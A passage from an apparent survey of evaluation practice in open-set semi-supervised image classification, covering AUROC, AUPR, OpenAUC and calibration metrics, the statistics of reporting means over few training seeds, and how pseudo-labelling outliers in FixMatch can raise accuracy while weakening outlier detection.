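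Many papers, including *What Information Matters?*, recommend AUPR over AUROC when outliers are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often repeat it without a citation or credit it to papers that don't argue for it. Their mathematical case starts from two formulas, in which $t$ is the score of a random outlier:

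$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPR}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s(x)\ge t)}\right]$$

The denominator in the AUPR formula is the share of all inputs that the detector flags at $t$. This share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking lower AUPR more. If an inlier scores just above an outlier, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises AUPR more when they are near the top.

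On this account, the choice between AUROC and AUPR depends on which mistakes matter. AUPR suits a reviewer who has time to check only the few highest-scoring images. If missing an outlier is the most serious mistake, the outliers near the bottom of the ranking matter most, and AUPR gives them the least weight, however rare outliers are.

This is a good reason not to replace AUROC with AUPR automatically, but users still can't predict a reviewer's workload from AUROC. An AUPR from the animals-and-vehicles split, where 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images are outliers, is also of little use to someone who expects 1%. If the paper reports TPR and FPR at a fixed threshold, that user can predict the workload by putting $\pi=0.01$ into the formula for precision, assuming that the new outliers resemble those in the test.

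### Do the accepted images get the right class?

Papers on open-set recognition, where a classifier must also reject unknown classes, often use the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. It combines two rates. The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of inliers that the model both accepts and classifies correctly, and the miss rate is the share of outliers that it accepts:

$$\text{CCR}(t)=P\big(s(x_{\text{in}})<t,\ \hat y=y\big),\qquad \text{Miss}(t)=P\big(s(x_{\text{out}})<t\big)=1-\text{TPR}(t)$$

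The curve plots CCR against the miss rate, which these papers usually call the false positive rate because they treat known classes as positive. The area under it is

$$\text{AUOSCR}=\int_0^1 \text{CCR}\;d(\text{Miss})$$

When the detector accepts everything, the correct classification rate (CCR) equals closed-set accuracy. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on distinguishing very similar classes, calls AUROC flawed because the metric ignores classification accuracy. It reports the area under the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, together with CCR at a 5% miss rate. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) also uses OSCR as its main measure, with AUROC as a secondary one.

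Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, showed that this kind of area can be written as a probability over pairs, as AUROC can:

$$\text{OpenAUC}=P\big(\hat y(x_{\text{in}})=y\ \text{ and }\ s(x_{\text{out}})>s(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

A pair counts toward OpenAUC only if the model classifies the inlier correctly and gives the outlier the higher score. Suppose the model in the worked example misclassifies one of its four inliers. If that inlier is the one at 0.1, which all three outliers outscore, three of the ten correctly ordered pairs no longer count and OpenAUC is 7/12. If it is the one at 0.6, which only two outliers outscore, OpenAUC is 8/12. In both cases accuracy is 75% and AUROC is 10/12.

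The difference makes sense in practice. The detector accepts the image with a score of 0.1 at almost any threshold, so the user would nearly always receive the wrong class. It flags the image with a score of 0.6 at many thresholds, and when it does, the wrong class does no harm.

How much this matters depends on the two numbers. A pair fails to count if the inlier is misclassified, if the order is wrong, or both, which gives limits on OpenAUC:

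$$\text{Accuracy}+\text{AUROC}-1\ \le\ \text{OpenAUC}\ \le\ \min(\text{Accuracy},\text{AUROC})$$

Here are the limits for the CIFAR-10 results with 100 labels per class from Saito and colleagues, who used vehicles as outliers, and Wallin and colleagues, who used CIFAR-100:

| Method and outliers | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | Possible OpenAUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch, vehicles | 92.9 | 99.7 | 92.6 to 92.9 |
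| OpenMatch, CIFAR-100 | 92.2 | 93 | 85.2 to 92.2 |
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100 | 92.7 | 66 | 58.7 to 66 |
| FixMatch, vehicles | 70.2 | 60.4 | 30.6 to 60.4 |

When the models are tested against vehicles, closed-set accuracy and AUROC together determine OpenMatch's OpenAUC almost exactly, but they leave a 30-point range of possible values for FixMatch. A combined measure such as OpenAUC is therefore most informative when neither accuracy nor AUROC is close to 100%.

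Like AUROC, OpenAUC is limited because it averages over all thresholds. Wang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to catch nearly all unknown objects, so only the part of the curve with a low miss rate matters for that use. They suggest measuring only the area under that part, although it is harder to optimise in training.

Balanced accuracy with an extra "unknown" class also combines classification and detection, but at a single threshold. It weights every class equally, so outlier detection makes up one seventh of the score with six known classes but only 1/51 with 50. On the 50/50 split of CIFAR-100, a model with 70% accuracy on the known classes that accepts every outlier scores 68.6%, and a perfect detector would raise this to 70.6%. Balanced accuracy can still fall sharply if the detector rejects inliers, but with many known classes it is a weak test of whether the model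 detects outliers.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem with normalised accuracy, a weighted average of accuracy on known and unknown images. On two of their benchmarks, the threshold that scored best detected very few outliers. Operational open-set accuracy gives known and unknown samples equal weight, but it needs a threshold set in advance. *SmoothOperator* leaves it out because setting that threshold requires a substitute set of outliers, often from another dataset.

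An average over all the known classes can also hide a failure in one of them. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on handwritten digits, with the letters a to m as labelled outliers. Some of these letters resemble digits, such as "i" and "l", which look like 1, and "g", which looks like 9. Two of the training methods push the network's internal features for outliers towards zero, and they also pushed the features for 1 and 9 in that direction. With those methods, CCR at the chosen threshold was between 58.1% and 88.7% for 1, but above 96.7% for digits other than 1 and 9.

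On the hardest ImageNet test, the same two methods kept a high AUROC with the softmax score but did worse on some of the known classes. An unlabelled pool containing lookalikes of a known class might cause a similar problem, although these experiments used labelled outliers.

There is also a theoretical reason why AUROC can't stand in for reliability. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that the best possible score for separating outliers from inliers is

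$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the densities of the two kinds of input. The formula contains nothing about the classifier's errors. A blurry cat that the model takes for a dog can be a perfectly ordinary inlier.

One study tested 14 ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled. It ranked the methods by AUROC for OOD detection, and then by how well their uncertainty scores picked out images on which the model did worse than the best possible predictor. The two rankings largely disagreed, and each was stable across seeds, so random variation doesn't explain the difference.

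### AUROC doesn't check whether scores are probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Halving every score in the worked example keeps AUROC at 0.83, but the highest score drops to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and be badly miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match how often it is right.

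Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) as a measure that rewards a clear gap between the scores of inliers and outliers. It averages the false positive rate and the miss rate over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For scores in that range, the definition simplifies to

$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1+\bar s_{\text{in}}-\bar s_{\text{out}}}{2}$$

where $\bar s_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{out}}$ are the mean scores of inliers and outliers. Halving the scores in the example worsens AUTC from 0.34 to 0.42, although a halved threshold would give exactly the same decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and also that well-calibrated scores need not bunch near 0 and 1 as AUTC rewards. So AUTC doesn't measure calibration either.

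Expected calibration error (ECE) does. It sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. *CaliMatch* uses 15 bins and reports ECE for its OOD detector alongside F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. These are the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five runs, with 60% outliers in the unlabelled pool:

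| Method | Detection F1 | Detection ECE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 0.881 | 0.126 |
| CaliMatch | 0.883 | 0.064 |
| CaliMatch without classifier calibration | 0.909 | 0.080 |

CaliMatch and OpenMatch have almost the same F1, but CaliMatch's calibration error is about half as large. Leaving out the step that calibrates the classifier improves F1 but worsens calibration error. F1 here depends only on whether each score falls above or below 0.5, and *CaliMatch* doesn't report AUROC. The results show that a method can make good decisions even when its scores are poor probabilities, and the halving example shows why AUROC would miss the difference in calibration.

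A detector that is calibrated on a benchmark may not stay calibrated in use, because calibration depends on how common outliers are. In the CIFAR-10 test set behind these figures, 40% of images are outliers. If a detector perfectly calibrated on that set gives an image a 50% chance of being an outlier, the correct probability for the same image would be about 1.5% if outliers made up only 1% of inputs and nothing else changed.

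### Is AUROC misleading?

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set classification because, they say, it evaluates only outlier detection and can lead to wrong conclusions. In their easiest test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes include vehicles, devices and food. The table compares three detectors on one network. The researchers trained this network to spread its probability evenly over the breeds when given an outlier, using other four-legged animals as the labelled outliers. One of the detectors, OpenMax, compares an image's features with the average features of each class.

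| Detector | AUROC (%) | CCR at 0.1% miss rate (%) | CCR at 1% (%) | CCR at 10% (%) | Closed-set accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 97.9 | 21.1 | 49.6 | 67.3 | 68.4 |
| Largest softmax probability | 96.6 | 17.0 | 40.8 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| OpenMax | 95.4 | 36.2 | 58.6 | 67.2 | 68.9 |

OpenMax has the lowest AUROC. But if the system may accept only one unknown image in a thousand, OpenMax accepts and correctly classifies 36.2% of the dogs, compared with 21.1% for the largest logit. At a miss rate of 10%, the two methods perform equally well.

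This is strong evidence that the best detector depends on the miss rate a user can tolerate. It is weaker evidence for the complaint that AUROC leaves out classification, because closed-set accuracy is nearly the same for all three detectors. Most of the difference comes from how many correctly classified dogs each detector rejects. This difference barely affects AUROC because miss rates below 1% can contribute at most one percentage point to the area under the curve.

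A combined area such as AUOSCR has the same weakness, and Bisgin and colleagues don't recommend it either. They also object that with some methods, many images get a softmax probability that rounds to 1, so no threshold reaches a very low miss rate and the curves stop at different points. They prefer to read CCR off the curve at several fixed miss rates. On their hardest test, where unknown classes resemble known ones, no method was clearly best on the unknown images.

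The case for AUROC is strongest when researchers compare methods without a particular use in mind. McDermott and colleagues argue that researchers then have no reason to favor correcting one ranking mistake over another, so a measure that treats all mistakes equally is appropriate. That argument no longer applies once researchers know how a method will be used and how serious each kind of error is.

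Unlike F1, AUROC also has a fixed reference point, since random scores give 0.5 whatever the share of outliers. On the 50/50 split of CIFAR-100, flagging every test image as an outlier gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. *CaliMatch* reports F1 scores of 0.696 for OpenMatch and 0.687 for CaliMatch on that split, so neither detector does much better than flagging everything. MTCF scored 0.001 because it accepted nearly all the images. AUROC would show whether the detectors rank images badly or whether 0.5 is just a poor threshold for them, which these F1 scores don't show.

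Recent work tends to report AUROC alongside other measures. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unusual conditions in reinforcement learning, uses AUROC as its main threshold-free measure but also reports errors at a chosen threshold and how long it takes to raise an alarm. The four researchers who wrote the 2024 objection also co-wrote the 2026 study by van den Bergh and colleagues, which takes a milder position. That study relies mainly on AUOSCR and operational open-set accuracy, but also reports AUROC and closed-set accuracy because they are easier to interpret.

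Papers on open-set semi-supervised learning could report more measures with very little extra work. A reader can calculate every measure in this section from each test image's true class, predicted class and OOD score, plus, for some measures, the detector's threshold and predicted probabilities. A paper that published these values would let readers compare the same models at whatever miss rates suit their needs, without retraining them.

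## What a mean and spread over three or five runs can show

Training the same method twice rarely gives the same accuracy, so papers on open-set semi-supervised learning usually repeat each experiment three or five times and report the mean and standard deviation, as in 89.87 ± 1.26. How much a reader can conclude from these figures depends on the number of runs and what changed between them.

### What changes from run to run

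A random seed can determine the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them. In some experiments it also determines which images are labeled, which probably matters a lot when each class has only five labeled images.

Saito and colleagues ran OpenMatch on three "folds" of each CIFAR dataset. Their known classes on CIFAR-10 are always the animals, so a fold there presumably means a different sample of labelled images. On ImageNet-30 they trained three times on a single fold, so the ± 1.0 on OpenMatch's 10.4% error doesn't include variation from the choice of labelled images. Wallin and colleagues drew five different samples of labelled images for each CIFAR test. *CaliMatch* reports results over five random seeds on its four smaller datasets and three on ImageNet, but a seed could change the labelled sample, the randomness in training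 or both.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of variance at a time, over 200 seeds, on five supervised tasks including CIFAR-10. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search had about the same effect as changing the starting weights. Their resampling changed the test images as well as the training images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the labelled sample.

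If all the runs share an arbitrary choice, such as one labelled sample, extra runs can't average it out. Suppose a single run has variance $\sigma^2$ and the shared choice gives the runs a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the mean of $k$ runs is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With a correlation of $\rho=0.5$ between runs, going from 3 runs to 100 reduces the variance of the mean only from $0.67\sigma^2$ to $0.51\sigma^2$. The reported spread doesn't reveal this, because it reflects only the factors that varied between runs. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging many runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied.

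### From a spread to an interval

For $n$ runs with results $x_i$ and mean $\bar x$, the sample standard deviation, the standard error and the 95% t-interval are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad \bar x\pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard deviation describes how much single runs vary. The standard error describes how far the mean is likely to lie from the average of an endless series of runs. The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is large for small $n$ because $s$ is itself only a rough estimate:

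| Runs | $t_{n-1}$ | Half-width of the 95% interval | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 $s$ | 0.52 $s$ to 6.3 $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 $s$ | 0.60 $s$ to 2.9 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ | 0.69 $s$ to 1.8 $s$ |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 $s$ | 0.76 $s$ to 1.5 $s$ |

So 89.87 ± 1.26 over three runs gives an interval from about 86.7 to 93.0, much wider than the printed ± range. Two more runs would roughly halve its width. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning (training agents by reward), the half-width averaged over tasks was about 40% of the mean score with three seeds and 22% with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear.

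The t-interval assumes that the runs are independent and their results roughly normal. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a normal distribution was a good fit for test error in their tasks, but it is a poor fit for an AUROC close to 1, which can fall much further than it can rise. The calculation also assumes that the printed spread was computed with $n-1$ in the denominator. Some software uses $n$ by default, in which case the half-width is 3.0 times the printed spread for three runs and 1.4 times for five.

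### Two gains from gradient rectification

The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues proposes Geometric Gradient Rectification (GGR), an addition to existing methods. At each training step, GGR compares the update from the labelled images with the update from the unlabelled ones. If they conflict, it removes the part of the unlabelled update that opposes the labelled one. Below are two of the paper's closed-set results with IOMatch, a method that treats all outliers as one extra class, each averaged over three seeds.

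| Test | IOMatch (%) | IOMatch with GGR (%) | Gain | Welch's t | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 known classes, 10 labels per class | 63.00 ± 1.51 | 63.18 ± 1.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −3.0 to 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 known classes, 5 labels per class | 89.87 ± 1.26 | 91.87 ± 1.44 | 2.00 | 1.81 | −1.1 to 5.1 |

Welch's t divides the gain by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_B-\bar x_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n+s_B^2/n}}$$

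With three runs per method and spreads like these, the t-statistic (the difference in means divided by its standard error) has to exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The gain on CIFAR-100 is much too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation. The two-point gain on CIFAR-10 could well be real, but its p-value is about 0.15, so three runs per method are too few to tell.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest instead estimating how often one run of the new method would beat one run of the old. They want that probability to be at least 75%, with an interval that excludes 50%. If the results are normally distributed, the estimates here are 54% for CIFAR-100 and 85% for CIFAR-10. The 85% comes from the same six runs as the gain, so it is just as uncertain.

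These figures may slightly favor GGR. In another test with 20 known CIFAR-100 classes, Chen and colleagues report 55.78 ± 0.02 for OpenMatch. If they tested on all 2,000 images of those classes, accuracy moves in steps of 0.05 points, and the three runs must have scored 55.75, 55.80 and 55.80. The standard deviation of those scores matches the reported 0.02 with division by $n$, but rounds to 0.03 with division by $n-1$. If the whole table divides by $n$, the t statistic for the two-point gain drops to about 1.5.

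The paper reports nominally the same CIFAR-10 comparison a second time, in a table that compares GGR with other ways of handling conflicting updates. In that table, IOMatch improves from 89.78% to 93.43% with GGR, a gain of 3.65 points instead of 2.00. DAC, the method from *Diversify and Conquer*, scores 86.69% without GGR in the main table and 89.96% in the second. This 3.27-point difference is more than three times the 0.94 points that GGR adds to DAC in the main table.

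*What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, works out how many seeds a claim needs. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. These numbers match the standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\delta$ at the 5% level:

$$n\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

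For the CIFAR-10 runs above, $\sigma$ is about 1.35 points, so the formula gives eight runs per method to detect a gain of 2 points, 29 for 1 point and 115 for half a point. It slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small.

The direction of GGR's results is better evidence for it. Accuracy rises with GGR in all 27 closed-set comparisons on the CIFAR datasets and all six on ImageNet-30. This consistency is hard to explain if GGR does nothing, but it is also surprising if the runs are independent. If the true gains equal the reported ones and the spreads are right, about eight of the 27 CIFAR comparisons should have come out negative by chance. Chen and colleagues gave every method identical data splits, which may have made the results with and without GGR rise and fall together. Choices made after seeing some results could produce the same pattern, although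 using one GGR configuration in all the main experiments left less room for them. The results of individual runs would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Comparing runs in pairs

If both methods train on the same labelled images in each run, a lucky sample helps both, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of the luck. The variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(B-A)=\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

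A paired t-test uses the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ differences, but with three pairs the threshold for t rises from about 2.8 to 4.3. The two-point gain on CIFAR-10 would reach that threshold only if the standard deviation of the three differences were below about 0.8 points, which requires a correlation above 0.83 between the paired results. Readers can't check this from two separate means and spreads, but they could if the three differences were printed.

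Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, tried a paired comparison on ordinary CIFAR-10 classification with three seeds. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, raised accuracy by 1.82 points on average. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.17, and Du's paired test gave 0.25. The paired test flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Three differences allow only eight combinations of signs, and at least two of them always give a mean that far from zero, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.25. It was 0.24 in some of Du's other comparisons because the signs are sampled at random.

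Du presents this strictness as a guard against overclaiming and expects the test to become more useful with five or more seeds. But with five pairs, the lowest p-value to expect is still about 2/32, or 0.0625, and at least six pairs are needed for it to fall below 0.05. A non-significant result with five or fewer pairs is therefore not evidence for or against the method.

Du also calculated a bootstrap interval by repeatedly drawing three differences with replacement from the original three and averaging them. It ran from 0.37 to 2.62 points, which excludes zero. With three runs, such an interval is too narrow because no average can fall outside the smallest and largest differences, and even that full range misses the true median difference a quarter of the time. The paired t-test can reach significance with three pairs, but only by assuming that the differences are normally distributed.

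### A failed run inside a good average

T2T, a 2021 method, combines one-vs-all detectors with an extra task of recognising how far an image has been rotated. Wallin and colleagues ran one test of it with CIFAR-100 as the known data and 2,500 labels, and reported an AUROC of 0.80 ± 0.40 over five runs. Four runs at 1 and one at 0 would give exactly these numbers if the spread is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by $n$.

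For values between 0 and 1 with mean $m$, the standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.40 for a mean of 0.80. It reaches that limit only when every value is 0 or 1, so apart from rounding, a reported mean of 0.80 and standard deviation of 0.40 imply that every run had an AUROC of 0 or 1. If the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by $n-1$, other combinations are possible, but at least one run must still have had an AUROC below 0.1. This is an inference from two rounded numbers, since the table doesn't list individual runs.

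T2T probably ranked the images perfectly in four runs and exactly backwards in one, so no run was near the mean of 0.80. The t-interval extends from about 0.24 to 1.36, although AUROC can't exceed 1. T2T's accuracy in the same test was 58.44 ± 18.14%, so its classification also varied widely between runs. OpenMatch's AUROC on noise images has similarly large spreads.

A method that either works or fails is best summarized by its failure rate, but five runs give only a very rough estimate of it. One failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, and even five successes don't rule out a failure rate of 45%. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds, reports that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn a task takes 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference takes 369.

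Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee that other measures are stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports the share of inputs for which there is a proof that small changes can't change a network's answer. Over ten seeds, that share had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. The paper cites a 2021 study by Picard in which ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds.

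The simplest remedy is to report the result of every run. Five AUROCs take up hardly more space than a mean and a spread, and a reader would immediately see a failure like T2T's. Other researchers could also use the individual results to redo the statistics later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) credits, in its acknowledgements, researchers who provided individual runs from their earlier papers.

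### What "± 0.00" leaves out

Wallin and colleagues give AUROC to two decimal places, so a spread below 0.005, or half a percentage point, appears as ± 0.00. Copying results between papers can lose more information. Saito and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.4 ± 0.7% for OpenMatch on ImageNet-30. The later SeFOSS comparison gives this result as 0.96 ± 0.00, although a spread of 0.007 rounds to 0.01.

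Even a spread of exactly zero would leave out the error from having a limited number of test images. Every run uses the same test set, so if its outliers happen to be easy, they are easy in all five runs. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates this error for an AUROC of $A$:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_{\text{out}}-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_{\text{in}}-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}}$$

where $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$. These two expressions approximate the effect of comparing each image with many others, and they assume a particular shape for the scores. For OpenMatch's 0.93 with 10,000 CIFAR-10 inliers and 10,000 CIFAR-100 outliers, the standard error is about 0.002, so the 95% interval is roughly ± 0.004. ImageNet-30 has 2,000 test images from known classes and 1,000 from outlier classes. At an AUROC of 0.97 the interval there is about ± 0.008, nearly as large as the 0.01 between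 OpenMatch and SeFOSS.

A bootstrap avoids the assumption about the scores. The researcher draws new sets of inliers and outliers from the test images, with replacement, and recalculates AUROC each time. The middle 95% of a thousand or so results gives the interval. To compare two detectors, the researcher should use the same draws for both, because the same images tend to be difficult for both. Neither approach accounts for the choice of outlier classes, since both treat the test outliers as a random sample of the outliers that matter.

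The spread in accuracy over several runs also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from a finite test set. In a CIFAR-10 test, Wallin and colleagues measured 92.7% for FixMatch and 92.2% for OpenMatch, with spreads of only 0.14 and 0.15 points over five runs. Based on those runs alone, the half-point gap is clear, with a t-statistic of about 5. But with 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.27 points, which is larger than either spread. If exactly one of the two models is right on 6% of the images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.24 points. In that case, FixMatch is reliably better on these 10,000 images but only probably better on a new set.

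Bouthillier and colleagues found that this calculation, which treats each test image as an independent trial, matched most of the variation they saw from resampling data. The certified-robustness paper also cites a 2023 study by Jordan in which seeds that did well on one test set did hardly any better on another, with a correlation of 3.1%. But in the language-model experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was about twice the test-set error bar that papers usually quote. A result therefore needs estimates of both kinds of error. If the two are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors.

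### Are CaliMatch's eight tests really eight?

Comparing methods over several datasets can make up for having few runs on each. *CaliMatch* uses a Friedman test on accuracy for this, covering eight scenarios. The test ranks the $k$ methods within each of the $N$ scenarios and asks whether their average ranks $\bar R_j$ differ more than chance would allow:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

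The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, with CaliMatch ranked first. Recalculating from its accuracy table for the eight semi-supervised methods gives an average rank of 1.1 for CaliMatch and 2.9 for OpenMatch. The test statistic is 43.2, which is very unlikely to arise by chance if the scenarios are independent.

The eight scenarios aren't independent, because they are four datasets, each tested with 30% and 60% outliers in the unlabelled pool. Both versions of a dataset use the same classes and the same number of labels, and they share one labels-only baseline in the table. On SVHN, all eight methods finish in the same order in both versions. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, only two neighbouring methods swap places. Averaging the two versions of each dataset leaves four scenarios and gives a statistic of 23.3, with a p-value of about 0.0015, so the methods still clearly differ.

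The Friedman test doesn't establish that CaliMatch beats its closest rival, because it tests only whether all the methods are equal, and two of them are near the bottom in almost every scenario. CaliMatch is more accurate than OpenMatch in all eight scenarios. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of 0.008 if all eight scenarios are independent but 0.125 if only four are. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that tests across datasets have very little power when a paper uses only three to five.

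Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. *CaliMatch* applies a second Friedman test to the full method and versions with parts removed. On TinyImageNet, the full method scores 44.66% and the version without calibration of the outlier detector scores 44.65%, but this 0.01-point difference counts as a full rank. Such a small lead can easily change with the seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a paper on tools for interpreting neural networks, the winning variant changed across three seeds on 25 of 34 metrics.

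The five runs on each dataset are more informative than the ranks. Welch's t for CaliMatch against OpenMatch is at least 3.8 in all four CIFAR tests, where about 2.6 would be enough for significance. It is below 2 in both TinyImageNet tests and in the SVHN test with 30% outliers. CaliMatch's higher accuracy is therefore well supported on the CIFAR datasets and uncertain on TinyImageNet. The evidence on detection is weaker. CaliMatch has the higher F1 on three of the four datasets, but two of those leads are 0.003 or less.

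## How learning from unlabelled data can raise accuracy and lower detection

FixMatch trains on any unlabelled image that it classifies with enough confidence, which can include outliers. In most of the tests below, training this way made the classifier much more accurate on the known classes but worse at detecting unknown ones, and a single training step can have both effects.

### One wolf in the pool

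Suppose the known classes are the ten in CIFAR-10 and the unlabelled pool also contains CIFAR-100 images, including a wolf. Saito and colleagues note that pseudo-labels normally spread from labelled images to similar unlabelled ones, but an outlier has no labelled neighbours. The labelled images closest to the wolf are of dogs. If the wolf gets the confident pseudo-label "dog", FixMatch trains the network to classify a strongly augmented view of it as a dog too.

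Let $p_k$ be the probabilities for the strong view. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}(k=\text{dog})$$

A small step of size $\eta$ therefore raises the dog logit by $\eta(1-p_{\text{dog}})$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_k$. The final layer computes each logit from the image's feature vector $f$ and a weight vector $w_k$ for the class, so the loss also pushes the features in the direction

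$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial f}=w_{\text{dog}}-\sum_k p_k w_k$$

Each step moves the wolf's features towards the weight vector for dogs and away from the weighted average of all the classes' weight vectors. After many steps, the wolf's features lie close to those of real dogs.

Its OOD score falls at the same time. The softmax score falls because the probability of "dog" rises. For energy, the change is approximately

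$$\Delta E\approx-\eta\Big(p_{\text{dog}}-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

The bracket can't be negative if "dog" is the most probable class, because the sum of squared probabilities never exceeds the largest probability. For example, if the strong view has a logit of 3 for "dog" and 0 for the other nine classes, the probability of "dog" is 0.69 and the energy is −3.37. One step with $\eta=1$ raises the probability to 0.76 and lowers the energy to −3.59. A real update changes weights that all images share, so the numbers would differ.

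Training lowers the energy of real dogs too, so AUROC falls only if the energy of outliers falls more, bringing it closer to that of inliers. This may happen because the bracket in the formula is 0.20 for this wolf but only 0.01 for a dog that the model already classifies with 99% confidence. The dog's energy therefore barely changes, while the wolf's drops towards it.

The same step may still improve the classifier. To match a heavily distorted image of a wolf to the undistorted one, the network has to use features that survive distortion, such as the shape of the ears and muzzle. Those features also help it tell dogs from cats. Fan and colleagues describe many outliers as natural augmentations of the known classes, which can help classification "if used carefully". The closed-set test contains no wolves, so calling a wolf a dog is never counted as an error. Learning to call wolves cats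 could still lower accuracy, because the network would treat dog-like features as evidence for cats.

### FixMatch and SeFOSS on the same pool

Wallin and colleagues designed SeFOSS to learn from outliers without giving them a class. For every unlabelled image, it compares the network's features for the weak view, $f^{w}$, with those for the strong view, $f^{s}$, and rewards similarity:

$$\ell_s=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\frac{h(f^{s}_b)\cdot f^{w}_b}{\lVert h(f^{s}_b)\rVert\,\lVert f^{w}_b\rVert}$$

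where $h$ is a linear map that the network learns. Only images with low energy, which are probably inliers, also get pseudo-labels. A third loss pushes the energy of probable outliers up.

The table shows part of the comparison with FixMatch and with a model trained on the labelled images alone. Each result is an average over five samples of labelled images, and all three models use energy as the OOD score.

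| Known data and labels | Outliers | Labels only: accuracy (%) / AUROC | FixMatch | SeFOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | CIFAR-100 | 54.51 / 0.62 | 92.70 / 0.66 | 91.49 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | CIFAR-100 | 75.57 / 0.74 | 94.07 / 0.69 | 93.73 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | CIFAR-10 | 34.62 / 0.61 | 71.95 / 0.46 | 68.48 / 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | 59.12 / 0.71 | 77.72 / 0.51 | 77.63 / 0.83 |

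With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, FixMatch and SeFOSS have about the same closed-set accuracy, but SeFOSS's AUROC is 0.23 higher. That gap is far larger than the variation between runs.

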